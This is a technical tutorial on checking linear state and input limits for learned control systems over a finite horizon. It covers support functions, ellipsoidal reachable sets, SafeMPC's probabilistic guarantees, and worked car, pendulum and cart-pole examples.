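# Checking linear limits on states and inputs of learned control systems over a finite horizon, with high-probability guarantees

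## Linear limits, reachable sets and what a passed check means

A control system measures the state of a machine, chooses an input, and repeats this many times a second. Both the state and the input have limits. A car, for example, has to stay in its lane, and its steering turns only so far. In control theory, reachability analysis computes every state the machine could reach before it moves, so that an engineer can check them all against limits like these. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021), a survey of the field, contrasts this with simulation, which can find bad behaviour but never covers every possible scenario. The survey dates the first tools for nontrivial continuous systems to the early 2000s.

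Those tools assumed that the machine's equations were known. Learning makes the problem harder because a model fitted to data has an error whose exact size is unknown, and a neural network that picks the inputs is too complicated to analyse by hand.

### A system with a learned part

Let time advance in steps. At step t the system has a state x(t), a short list of numbers, and receives an input u(t). It then moves to

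x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

For a car in a lane, the state could consist of the distance from the lane centre and the sideways speed, and the input could be the sideways acceleration that the steering produces. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) also use a car as their running example in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the lane limits the state, and the physical range of acceleration and steering angle limits the input.

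A linear constraint is a limit of the form a·x ≤ b, where a is a list of weights, a·x is the weighted sum of the state's entries, and b is a number. The states that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. "No more than 0.9 m left of centre" is one linear constraint, and the limit at the right-hand edge of the lane is another. A constraint can also combine entries. If x₁ is the offset in metres and x₂ is the sideways speed in metres per second, then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.95 means that the offset will be at most 0.95 m after another second at the same sideways speed. Several linear constraints together bound a polytope, a region with flat sides.

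Either the model f or the controller that chooses u can be learned. Koller and colleagues use a learned model. They split f into a known part, typically from physics, and an unknown error, which they estimate with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a mean and a standard deviation at every point. A learned controller is a trained rule u = π(x), usually a neural network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that computes guaranteed bounds for neural networks, allows both in the system x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where f may itself be a network.

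Engineers know every weight of the learned controller π and can evaluate it at any state, but bounding its output over a whole region of states is hard. A learned dynamics model f has the same problem, and it also only approximates the car's motion. Software that encloses every possible output of a dynamics network therefore proves something about the network, and extending the proof to the car requires a separate bound on the network's error.

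### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can be in at that step, under any starting state, disturbance and model that the assumptions allow. The horizon is the number of future steps the check covers.

Exact reachable sets are mostly out of reach. For many kinds of system, Althoff and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system ever gets to a given state. This already holds for linear systems in discrete time once the inputs have to lie in a finite collection of points, lines or planes. A finite horizon makes the question decidable in some cases. In practice engineers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. (An under-approximation lies inside the reachable set. It can help to find violations, but it can never rule them out.)

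Three shapes do most of the work:

- A box allows each coordinate its own interval, with centre c and half-widths r₁, …, rₙ.
- An ellipsoid has a centre p and a shape matrix Q, and contains every x with (x−p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x−p) ≤ 1. When Q is diagonal, its entries are the squared half-widths.
- A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators. Its points are c plus each generator multiplied by any number between −1 and 1.

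### The containment test

A set S respects the limit a·x ≤ b if every point in S does. We can check this with the support function of S at a, written ρ(a), which is the largest value that a·x takes over S. If ρ(a) ≤ b, then a·x ≤ ρ(a) ≤ b for every x in S. Conversely, if every point in S respects the limit, then so does the point where a·x is largest, and therefore ρ(a) ≤ b. A polytope with m sides imposes m such limits, so checking it takes m support values per step. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to evaluate each set in only one direction per limit, without needing the set's full shape.

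For the three shapes the largest value has a closed form.

For a box with center c and half-widths r₁, …, rₙ, the largest value of a·x is ρ(a) = a·c + |a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ, because each coordinate of x can be set independently to the end of its interval that makes the sum larger.

For an ellipsoid with center p and shape matrix Q, ρ(a) = a·p + √(aᵀQa). This holds because each point can be written as x = p + Q^½v, where v has length at most 1, so a·x = a·p + (Q^½a)·v. The last term is largest when v is the unit vector along Q^½a, and it then equals the length of Q^½a, which is √(aᵀQa).

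For a zonotope, ρ(a) = a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₘ|, because each multiplier can be +1 or −1 independently of the others. A box is a zonotope whose generators all lie along the axes.

Limits on the input need one more step. If a plan consisted of fixed inputs, one could simply compare them with the limits. But the reachable sets of such a plan can quickly grow unreasonably large, as Koller and colleagues explain, since the computation leaves out the corrections that a controller would make later. They therefore plan with feedback, u = K(x−p) + k, where k is the planned input, p the centre of the current set, and K a matrix of gains that push the state back towards p. Now every state in the set calls for its own input, and the inputs form a set too. For an ellipsoid that set is again an ellipsoid, with centre k and shape matrix KQKᵀ. An input limit with weights H (a row) and bound h therefore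 becomes

Hk + √(H K Q Kᵀ Hᵀ) ≤ h.

The same idea works for sets of any shape. *Convex and Nonconvex Sublinear Regression with Application to Data-driven Learning* (Haddad and Halder, 2022) lists the general rule that the support function of AX + b at y equals y·b plus the support function of X at Aᵀy. So under linear feedback, an input limit is another linear limit on the state, in the direction KᵀHᵀ. This reduction doesn't work for a neural-network controller, whose outputs have to be bounded first.

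A system can reach its input limits well before its state limits. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) plans the rotation of a simulated spacecraft whose angular rates and control inputs must all stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The feedback gain on the first rate is −5, so an uncertainty of ±0.02 in that rate makes the first input vary by ±0.1. That is the input's full allowed range, while the rate itself may still be far from its limits.

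### A worked example

Take the car again, with the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.95, so that a = (1, 1). Suppose that at some step the over-approximation is an ellipsoid with centre p = (0.5, 0) and Q = diag(0.04, 0.09). The car is about half a metre left of centre, give or take 0.2 m, with a sideways speed of at most 0.3 m/s in either direction. Then

ρ(a) = 0.5 + √(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.5 + 0.361 = 0.861,

which is below 0.95, and the set passes.

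If we replace the ellipsoid with the smallest box around it, with half-widths 0.2 and 0.3, the largest value of x₁ + x₂ becomes 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the set fails the check even though the car and the limit are the same. The box reaches 1.0 at its corner (0.7, 0.3), where the car is at its leftmost position and also drifting left at its fastest. That corner is outside the ellipsoid because 0.2²/0.04 + 0.3²/0.09 = 2, and membership requires at most 1.

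A zonotope can give an even tighter bound when the uncertainties are correlated. In the zonotope with centre (0.5, 0) and generators (0.2, −0.1) and (0, 0.2), states further left tend to drift back to the right. The smallest box around this zonotope is the same as before, but ρ(a) is only 0.5 + |0.1| + |0.2| = 0.8.

For the input, let K = (−1, −0.5) and k = 0. With the ellipsoid, KQKᵀ = 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25, so the sideways acceleration stays between −0.25 and 0.25 m/s². The check against a limit of ±0.3 m/s² passes. With the box, the spread is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 m/s², which exceeds the limit, so the check fails.

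### Curved sets and obstacles

Ellipsoids, boxes and zonotopes are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of their points stays inside. Linear dynamics keep a convex set convex, but under nonlinear dynamics the true reachable set may bend like a crescent, so a convex shape might approximate it only crudely.

Filling in the crescent does not change the result of a check against linear limits. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and Haddad and Halder point out that a set and its closed convex hull have the same support function. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the set, so if a linear function is at most b on the set, it is also at most b on the hull. The test is exact for whatever set it receives, so all the conservatism, meaning the rejection of safe plans or systems, comes from using a set that extends beyond the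 hull of the true one.

Lew and colleagues show how much this can matter. For their spacecraft, they compute the hulls almost directly, by following extreme trajectories from a sample of directions and adding a margin for the directions in between. A standard alternative is to linearise the dynamics and pad the result with a worst-case bound on the error. They took a plan that satisfies the limits with their own sets and recomputed the sets using this alternative. It was ten times faster (35 microseconds against 350), but the padded sets were so much larger that a controller relying on them would have rejected the plan. Nothing in this example is learned, so the difference comes from the padding alone. In 100 simulated runs with random disturbances and starting states, the controller built on the tighter sets never broke a limit.

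Avoiding an obstacle differs from staying within a linear limit because the allowed region, everything outside the obstacle, is not convex. For example, a car might pass a parked van on the left or the right, depending on where it starts. No reachable state touches the van, but the convex hull of the two groups of states covers it. A collision check also has to compute an intersection, and *Ellipsotopes* (Kousik, Dai and Gao, 2021) notes that a method that represents sets only by their support functions can only over-approximate one. If the reachable set and the obstacle are both convex, one can look for a flat boundary that separates them, but this requires searching for the boundary's direction, which is already known for a lane edge.

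### Pass, fail, unknown

A passed check proves that the true reachable set lies inside the limits, because the over-approximation lies inside them and contains the true reachable set. If the check fails, we know only that some point of the over-approximation breaks a limit, and that point may be a state the car cannot reach, like the corner of the box above. Bjørn and colleagues call a failed inclusion check "inconclusive".

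When a check is inconclusive, one option is to tighten the sets. For linear systems in continuous time, Bjørn and colleagues start with long time steps because these take less computation. When a set fails the check, their algorithm goes back and tries again with a shorter step, which makes the set more accurate. The software in the tutorial by Li and colleagues splits the region of starting states into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately.

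Another is to look for an actual violation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification, the search for an input under which the system breaks its specification. A counterexample proves that the system can break its specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't. Verifiers that combine bounding with such a search have three possible answers, and the one Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

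With a learned model, a failed check does not prove that the real car will violate a limit, even if the computation is perfect. The reachable set covers every model that the data leave open, and the car follows just one of them. A violation under some admissible model means only that there is too little data to rule out a violation by the car.

A passed check is valid if the start, the disturbances and the model error are as assumed. Koller and colleagues note that their test guarantees the limits if the system stays in the computed ellipsoids, so the test is as reliable as the statistical model behind the ellipsoids. A pass also covers only the T steps of the horizon. A car can respect every limit for T steps and arrive at a state from which no steering can keep it within its limits. Koller and colleagues therefore also require the last set to lie in a terminal safe set, a region from which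 a known backup controller keeps the car within its limits.

### One probability for the whole drive

When the model comes from data, the sets contain the true state only with some probability, and it matters a great deal what that probability refers to. Koller and colleagues call a system δ-safe if

Pr[state and input are within their limits at every step t] ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a joint guarantee, with one probability covering all steps together: Pr[within limits at every step t] ≥ 1 − δ. In chance-constrained model predictive control, the controller plans over a finite horizon, applies the first input and plans again. The guarantee there typically covers each step separately: at every step t, Pr[within limits at t] ≥ 1 − δ.

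Suppose a planner has a 99% chance of staying within its limits at each of 50 steps, which is five seconds of driving at ten steps per second. The chance of a drive without any violation can then be anywhere from 50% to 99%. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, 50 × 1% = 50%, however the steps are related, so the chance of a drive without any is at least 50%. If the steps are independent, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If all the failures fall in the same drives, it is 99%.

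Independence is a poor assumption for a learned model's errors at different steps. If the tyres grip less than the model predicts, the predictions for steps 11 and 12 are wrong for the same reason. Koller and colleagues use this dependence. Their system is deterministic with a fixed unknown error, and they bound the probability of a single event, which is that the error lies within the model's confidence intervals at all the points the computation uses. When that event occurs, every reachable set contains the true state, and the probability of failure does not accumulate with the number of steps. The argument does not apply in the same form to systems with new disturbances at each step.

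Some planners apply the per-step 99% to each linear limit separately, which is weaker than applying it to all the limits together. A car with two lane edges and two steering limits then has 4 × 50 = 200 possible violations over 50 steps, each with a probability of up to 1%. The union bound on the probability of any violation is 200%, so it gives no guarantee for the whole horizon.

Requiring a higher probability at each step can give a joint guarantee over the whole horizon, but it makes the sets larger. For a joint guarantee of 99% over 50 steps, the union bound requires 99.98% at each step. Suppose the ellipsoid in the worked example contains a two-dimensional Gaussian state with probability 99%. To contain it with probability 99.98%, the ellipsoid must grow by a factor of 1.36 in every direction. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ then rises from 0.861 to 0.990, so the set no longer passes the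 check.

### Between the steps

A discrete-time model describes the real car only at the sampling instants, so a check based on it does not cover the car's states between them.

Suppose the limit is an offset of 0.95 m and the steps are half a second apart. At one step the car is at 0.90 m and moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, while the steering accelerates it inwards at 2 m/s². Half a second later it is back at 0.90 m. The car passes the check at both steps, but halfway between them it is at 0.9625 m, outside the limit.

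The remedy is to compute sets that cover whole intervals of time. Bjørn and colleagues take the convex hull of the set at the start of a step and the set at its end, which accounts for straight-line motion between them. They also enlarge the set at the end by a box that bounds how far the motion can bend. The size of that box shrinks roughly with the square of the step length. Similarly, under constant acceleration the car's path bulges beyond the straight line by at most one eighth of the acceleration times the squared step length, here 2 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.0625 m. With quarter-second steps the bulge would be about 0.016 m, and one could subtract that from the limit and still check only at the instants.

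## A pendulum and a cart-pole checked with ellipsoids

The worked example with the car started from a given ellipsoid. SafeMPC, a model predictive controller for partly unknown systems, computes its ellipsoids from a learned model and acts only on plans whose ellipsoids pass the containment test. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) and tested it on a simulated pendulum. In a 2019 extension, Koller and colleagues added another way of computing the ellipsoids and a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart that moves along a rail.

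With h for the known part of the dynamics and g for the unknown error, the next state is

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)),

where a Gaussian process (GP) supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of g. The method assumes that g stays within β standard deviations of μ, where β is a number the designer has to justify. The controller measures the state exactly. (If the measurements are off by a bounded amount, the computation can start from a set of states instead of a single one.)

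### From one ellipsoid to the next

Suppose the state lies in an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, and the controller applies u = K(x−p) + k. Koller and colleagues use five steps to build an ellipsoid that contains every possible next state.

The first step is to replace h with its linear approximation at the centre, h(p,k) + A(x−p) + B(u−k), where A and B contain the derivatives of h with respect to the state and the input. Because u−k = K(x−p), this equals h(p,k) + (A+BK)(x−p). A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, and the new one has centre h(p,k) and shape matrix (A+BK)Q(A+BK)ᵀ.

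They then add the GP's mean at the centre, μ(p,k), which moves the ellipsoid without changing its shape.

The third step bounds everything the approximation has left out. In coordinate j, the true next state differs from the approximate one by at most

dⱼ = βσⱼ + L·l + ½Mⱼ·l².

Here l is the largest distance between the centre (p,k) and any pair (x,u) that can occur in the set. The term βσⱼ covers the GP's error at the centre. The approximation uses the centre's value of g for the whole set, and the term L·l covers the error this can cause away from the centre. L is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much g can change per unit of distance. The last term covers the curvature of h, which a linear approximation misses, and Mⱼ bounds how fast the slope of h changes. In the pendulum experiment h is linear, so this term is zero.

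For a fixed input, l is the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis. The semi-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Q, as Messerer (2021), in *Some useful facts about ellipsoids and their application to robust optimal control*, sets out. (Koller and colleagues describe l as the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹, which does not fit their own definition of an ellipsoid.)

The bounds d₁, …, dₙ form a box, and the fourth step encloses this box in an ellipsoid. The correct shape matrix is n·diag(d₁², …, dₙ²), where n is the number of coordinates. Each semi-axis is √n times the box's half-width along that axis, and the box's corners lie on the ellipsoid's surface because the n terms dⱼ²/(n·dⱼ²) add to 1.

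Both papers print √n·diag(d₁, …, dₙ) instead, which can't be right because the entries of a shape matrix are squared lengths. For small errors, the printed formula makes the ellipsoid far too large. If a two-dimensional box has half-widths of 0.01, the formula gives semi-axes of 0.12, when 0.014 is enough. For large errors, the ellipsoid doesn't contain the box. If the half-widths are 1, the semi-axes are 1.19, but the corners of the box are 1.41 from its center. The rest of the derivation holds with the corrected matrix.

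The next state is now the sum of a point in the ellipsoid from the linear part and a point in the error ellipsoid. The set of all such sums is generally not an ellipsoid. Gaßmann and Althoff (2022), in *Implementation of Ellipsoidal Operations in CORA 2022*, a description of a reachability toolbox, therefore offer several ways to enclose it in one, including a search for the ellipsoid with the smallest volume. Koller and colleagues use a formula that needs no search. If the two shape matrices are Q₁ and Q₂, the enclosing ellipsoid has the shape matrix

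Q⁺ = (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂.

Any positive c gives a valid enclosure. They take c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, because this value minimizes the sum of the squared semi-axes. Messerer notes that one could also choose c so that the ellipsoid touches the true sum in one direction. Nothing would then be lost in the fifth step for a single linear limit, but the same ellipsoid must also be used for the other limits and the next time step.

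The car example shows the size of these effects. We use the ellipsoid from the worked example, with centre (0.5, 0) and Q = diag(0.04, 0.09), and the gains K = (−1, −0.5) with k = 0. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 s, so the offset changes by 0.1 times the sideways speed, and the speed by 0.1 times the sideways acceleration. If μ = 0, βσ = 0.002 in both coordinates, and L = 0.05, then l = 0.361 and each half-width of the error box is 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.361 = 0.020.

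In the direction of the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.95, the ellipsoid from the linear part reaches 0.363 beyond its centre and the box adds 0.020 + 0.020. The final ellipsoid reaches 0.403, so the largest value of x₁ + x₂ is 0.903 and the set satisfies the limit. The two enclosures add almost nothing in this direction because the limit faces a corner of the box, where the ellipsoid around the box is tight. They add more along the axes, where the final ellipsoid reaches 0.231 m from the centre but the linear part and the box together reach only 0.222 m.

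### Linearising the learned part as well

The recipe above uses only the GP's value at the centre and ignores its slope. In the 2019 extension Koller and colleagues also approximate g by a linear function, namely the tangent of the GP's mean μ at the centre. If Aμ and Bμ are the slopes of μ with respect to state and input, the matrix of the linear part becomes (A + Aμ) + (B + Bμ)K. The error bound becomes

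dⱼ = β(σⱼ + Lσ·l) + ½(Mⱼ + Mμ,ⱼ)·l²,

where Lσ bounds how fast the standard deviation changes and Mμ,ⱼ how fast the slope of μ changes.

This variant no longer needs the constant L, whose value an engineer had to assume because it described the unknown function g. The new constants describe h, μ and σ, which can all be inspected. The linear part now also includes the slope that the GP has learned. If the data show that the tyres pull the car back towards the centre, for example, the ellipsoid shrinks accordingly, whereas the original method only enlarges it on every side. The drawback is an added curvature term for μ. Koller and colleagues claim only that this variant may be less conservative.

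Linearisation is still used for propagation, as in the ellipsoidal tubes for neural-network models in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026).

### How the padding compounds

Applying the same procedure to each ellipsoid gives the set for the next step of the horizon. Since l grows with the size of the ellipsoid, larger sets receive more padding, so padding added at one step increases the padding at later steps.

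A system with a single coordinate is enough to see this. Suppose we know the starting state exactly, and let r be the half-width of the set around the planned trajectory. Say that the linear part multiplies r by 0.9 at each step, the Lipschitz term adds 0.3r, and βσ adds 0.05. Then

r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.3r + 0.05 = 1.2r + 0.05.

Starting from r = 0, the half-widths at steps 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.11, 0.182, 0.268 and 0.372. If the planned trajectory keeps a distance of 0.3 from a limit, the check fails at step 5.

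Without the Lipschitz term, r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.05. The half-width is then 0.285 at step 8 and first exceeds 0.3 at step 9, where it is 0.306. It levels off at 0.5, whereas with the Lipschitz term it grows without limit. Both versions have the same GP uncertainty at the centre, so the four-step difference in when they exceed 0.3 comes entirely from the allowance for how g might vary within the set.

Part of that allowance covers behaviour that no real system shows. At every step, the recipe uses the worst value of g within its bounds, regardless of the value it used one step earlier. It might use the highest possible value at one state and the lowest at nearly the same state a step later, which the real g cannot do because it is one fixed function.

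Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, tested how far the ellipsoids spread on a simulated pendulum. They trained a GP on 45 data points, planned 31 steps of 0.015 s, and compared the ellipsoids with the spread of trajectories under 200,000 functions drawn from the GP within its confidence bounds. The ellipsoids grew exponentially and covered a far larger region than the sampled trajectories, even though the horizon was less than half a second. Prajapat and colleagues attribute this to using global Lipschitz constants and assuming the worst case independently at each step. But their comparison used a fixed sequence of inputs, so there was no feedback to limit the ellipsoids' growth.

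In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) accept that the approach can ensure safety but call its conservatism "potentially prohibitive".

### What feedback gains and what it uses up

With feedback, the linear part multiplies deviations by A + BK instead of A, and a suitable K slows their growth. But feedback also spreads the inputs, and this spread takes up part of the range the input limits allow.

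A second step of the car example shows both effects. As before, the state limit is 0.95 and the acceleration must stay within ±0.3 m/s². The largest value of x₁ + x₂ in the starting set is 0.861.

| | No feedback | K = (−1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest x₁ + x₂ after one step | 0.920 | 0.903 |
| Largest x₁ + x₂ after two steps | 0.985 | 0.947 |
| Spread of the first input | 0 | ±0.250 |
| Spread of the second input | 0 | ±0.288 |
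| Spread of the third input | 0 | ±0.329 |

Without feedback, the set exceeds the state limit after two steps. With feedback, it stays just within the limit, but a plan with a third input fails because some states in the set would require 0.329 m/s², which is above the input limit. The input would reach its limit even sooner if the plan also had to steer, because the planned input k uses part of the same range.

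Feedback also adds to the padding, because g may depend on inputs as well as states and the distance l has to cover both. In the first step of the example, feedback raises l from 0.300 to 0.361 and the half-widths of the error box from 0.017 to 0.020. The contraction of the linear part outweighs this increase here, but making the gains stronger would eventually stop helping.

In their experiments, Koller and colleagues fix the gains K beforehand and optimise only the planned inputs k, because they found that optimising the gains too was numerically difficult and slow.

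### From a finite plan to safety for all time

Every SafeMPC plan must end in the terminal safe set, where the backup controller can take over. This set is also a polytope, so the planner checks it with the same support-function formula it uses for the other limits.

In the 2018 version, the backup controller must keep the system inside the terminal safe set forever, using only allowed inputs. The 2019 version lets the system leave the terminal safe set as long as the backup controller keeps it within the state limits from then on. The formal statement of this weaker assumption no longer mentions the backup controller's inputs, but they must still respect the input limits because δ-safety covers inputs as well as states.

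The system starts in the terminal safe set, with a stored plan that consists only of the backup controller. At every time step the algorithm does the following:

1. It searches for a new plan of T steps whose ellipsoids and inputs respect the limits and whose last ellipsoid lies in the terminal safe set.
2. If it finds one, this becomes the stored plan. If it does not, the algorithm deletes the part of the stored plan it has already carried out and appends the backup controller at the end.
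3. It applies the first control law of the stored plan and adds the observed transition to the data.

Suppose T = 4, a plan passes at time 10, and the searches at times 11 through 14 fail. The controller carries out the remaining three steps of the old plan at times 11, 12 and 13. At time 14 the state is in the terminal safe set, and the backup controller takes over until a search succeeds. The procedure is the same whether no safe plan existed or the solver missed one.

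The proof that this makes the system δ-safe is by induction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP's confidence intervals hold wherever the computation uses them, for every model fitted along the way. When they do, the ellipsoids of each stored plan contain the true state, and the plan ends in the terminal safe set. A new plan that passes has the same property. If no new plan passes, the rest of the old one still has it, even after the controller refits the model, because the old ellipsoids already covered the true system. So the limits hold at every step.

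This argument turns a check over T steps into a guarantee for all time, and a failed check does not compromise safety. But it does not guarantee that the controller makes progress on its task. That would require recursive feasibility, which Koller and colleagues do not prove. After one step, the horizon extends one step further, and the planner needs a final control law that keeps the new final ellipsoid within the terminal safe set. The backup controller keeps the real system safe from there, but the computed ellipsoid overestimates the reachable states and may extend outside the set. In the 2019 version, even the real system may leave the set. The controller could therefore spend long periods finishing old plans and using the backup controller, staying within the limits but not completing its task.

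Prajapat and colleagues use the same approach in their 2024 theorem. They carry out a plan that passed the check, then switch to an input that keeps the system in a terminal set. In the 2025 paper, they do prove recursive feasibility, but for sets built from sampled models instead of ellipsoids.

### Exploring with the pendulum

The 2018 and 2019 experiments use an inverted pendulum that is half a metre long and weighs 0.15 kg. A motor at the pivot applies an input between −1 and 1. Koller and colleagues explain that, with this limited input, the pendulum falls once it leans beyond a certain angle. (A limit of 1 newton-metre would exceed gravity's largest torque on this pendulum, 0.74, so the input is presumably scaled.) The known model h is a linear approximation around the upright position with too low a mass and no friction. The GP starts with 25 transitions that the backup controller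 produced inside the terminal safe set. The experiments fix β at 2 instead of using its theoretical value.

The aim was to learn as much as possible about the pendulum without letting it fall. In the first experiment, the planner could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. It chose the state and input where the GP's prediction was most uncertain, among those from which a safe plan led back to the terminal safe set. Koller and colleagues repeated this for horizons of one to five steps and measured how much information the collected data carried about the unknown g.

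With a horizon of one step, the planner could go only one step outside the terminal safe set, and the information gain soon levelled off. A horizon of four steps worked best. With five steps the planner became too cautious, because the last ellipsoid was so large that it fitted into the terminal safe set only if the trajectory stayed close to that set. An additional step gives the pendulum more time to return, but it also enlarges the ellipsoid, as in the scalar example.

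Short horizons yielded more informative measurements at first, when the GP was still uncertain and each extra step had a large downside. Longer horizons yielded more informative measurements later, as data accumulated. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon during operation once the current one brings in little new information.

In a second experiment the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. Four steps again gave the best result, and five did slightly worse.

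Neither experiment imposed limits on the angle or the speed. The planner had to respect the input limits and bring the last ellipsoid into the terminal safe set. Only the terminal condition kept the pendulum from falling. The pendulum results therefore do not show whether the intermediate ellipsoids are small enough to fit within realistic state limits.

### Two plans that share an input

Returning to safety often takes only a few steps, while judging progress on a task takes many more. In Koller and colleagues' example of a racing car, an emergency stop is over quickly, but the effect of a steering move before a bend shows only in the car's speed after the bend. A single horizon would have to serve both purposes, and it cannot be long when ellipsoids are used.

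A controller that plans for performance alone and then applies the nearest safe input can get stuck. In the 2019 paper, Koller and colleagues give a small example in which the state is an integer, the input adds −1, 0 or 1, and negative states are unsafe. The reward is 2 at state −1, 1 at state 1, and zero everywhere else. From state 0, the performance planner chooses an input of −1. The nearest safe input is 0, so the system stays at state 0 forever, although an input of 1 would take it to the best safe state.

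SafeMPC plans two trajectories at once and requires them to share the first input. The safety trajectory has T steps and uses the ellipsoids, while the performance trajectory has H steps and uses an approximate prediction that takes less computation but has no guarantee. The planner therefore searches for the input with the best predicted long-term result among those from which a safe return exists. On the pendulum, adding a performance trajectory of five steps improved exploration for every safety horizon except T = 1.

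### Driving the cart-pole

The second system is a cart with a pole hinged on top. The cart starts at position −2 and has to reach 2.6 without passing the end of the rail at 3.0. The pole starts upright and must stay within 90 degrees of vertical, and the input must stay between −5 and 5. These limits are all linear, so the cart-pole example uses the state test, which the pendulum example did not.

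The controller starts without any data. In each of eight episodes, it runs for 50 steps and then refits the GP to the observations. Koller and colleagues ran this procedure six times and averaged the results.

They compared SafeMPC, using a two-step safety horizon, with a baseline that has only the performance trajectory. The baseline enforces the limits through chance constraints on approximate predictions and has no terminal safe set or backup. The table gives the share of failed runs and the cost of the last episode, averaged over successful runs. The counts are calculated from the percentages and the 6 × 8 = 48 runs per setting.

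| Length of performance trajectory | Baseline: failed runs | SafeMPC: failed runs | Baseline: cost | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 0% | 282 | above 1000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% (5 of 48) | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% (9 of 48) | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The paper's strongest result is at 15 steps, where SafeMPC had no failures and a cost 7% above the baseline's. At 10 steps, its cost was four times the baseline's.

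Koller and colleagues define the cost as 0.1 times the squared distance to the target, summed over the episode. By that formula, a cart that never left its starting point would score 108, which is less than every cost in the table. Without the factor of 0.1 it would score 1,079, which fits the entry "above 1000", so the reported costs probably leave the factor out. If so, SafeMPC with 5 steps hardly moved the cart towards the target, and avoiding failures was not much of an achievement.

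The length of the safety trajectory also affected performance, which improved fairly steadily from episode to episode with one or two steps but fluctuated more with three or four. Koller and colleagues suspect that a longer safety trajectory permits bolder manoeuvres, after which the controller has to fall back on its stored plan more often. Without a performance trajectory, the controller found no reasonable strategy.

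Zero failures in 48 runs is also limited evidence that the failure rate is low. If the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 6% would still produce 48 clean runs about one time in twenty. The runs were not independent, because within each repetition the later episodes use a model trained on the earlier ones. If we count only the six repetitions, all six would be clean about one time in twenty even if each had a 39% chance of containing a failure. The difference from the baseline is clear at 5 and 15 steps but less clear at 10, where all five failures came from the baseline. If both controllers failed equally often and the runs were independent, that would happen about 3% of the time.

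The comparison also does not isolate the contribution of the ellipsoids. Koller and colleagues attribute the baseline's failures at 5 steps to its short horizon, and those at 15 steps to cases where the solver found no feasible plan and the controller had no fallback. A stored plan and a backup controller might have prevented many of the failures at 15 steps, even with the baseline's approximate predictions. Those predictions are also open to doubt, because sets from the same family of approximations were clearly smaller than the true spread in the pendulum test by Prajapat and colleagues.

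All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the backup controllers relied on knowledge that the learner was not supposed to have. In 2019 Koller and colleagues designed these controllers for both systems from the true dynamics, linearised around the upright position. In 2018 they had designed the pendulum's backup controller from the inaccurate known model, but derived its terminal safe set from the true region in which that controller can recover. The theorem assumes that such a set and controller are available. An engineer working on a real machine would have to find both while g is still unknown, which Koller and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for general systems.

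## Where the probability comes from and when it cannot be trusted

SafeMPC's safety proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the unknown error g stays within β standard deviations of the GP's mean. A theorem gives a suitable β, but only under conditions that are hard to check on a real machine.

### The mean and the standard deviation

The pair z = (x, u) combines a state x and an input u. For one entry of the state, the controller has recorded the difference yᵢ between the observed next value and the prediction of the known model h at each of n visited pairs z₁, …, zₙ. Each difference is g(zᵢ) plus measurement noise with standard deviation λ.

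A GP also needs a kernel k(z, z′), a function that sets how strongly the values of g at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|z−z′|²/(2ℓ²)). It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 once their distance exceeds the length-scale ℓ. The mean and variance are then

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(z),

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of visited points, k(z) lists those between z and each visited point, and y lists the recorded differences. Each entry of the state gets its own GP.

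With a single measurement of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the mean at the measured point is 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.10. One length-scale away, they are 0.30 and 0.80. Three length-scales away, they are 0.006 and 1.00, so the measurement has almost no effect there.

The measured values y appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. For a given kernel, the standard deviation σ depends only on where the controller has measured, so it stays small near the data even if the measured values are inconsistent with the kernel.

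### From standard deviations to a guarantee

With β = 2, the bound holds with about 95% probability at any single input, because a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean that often. A planner, however, compares many plans and selects those with the best predicted outcomes, which are often the ones whose predictions are too favorable.

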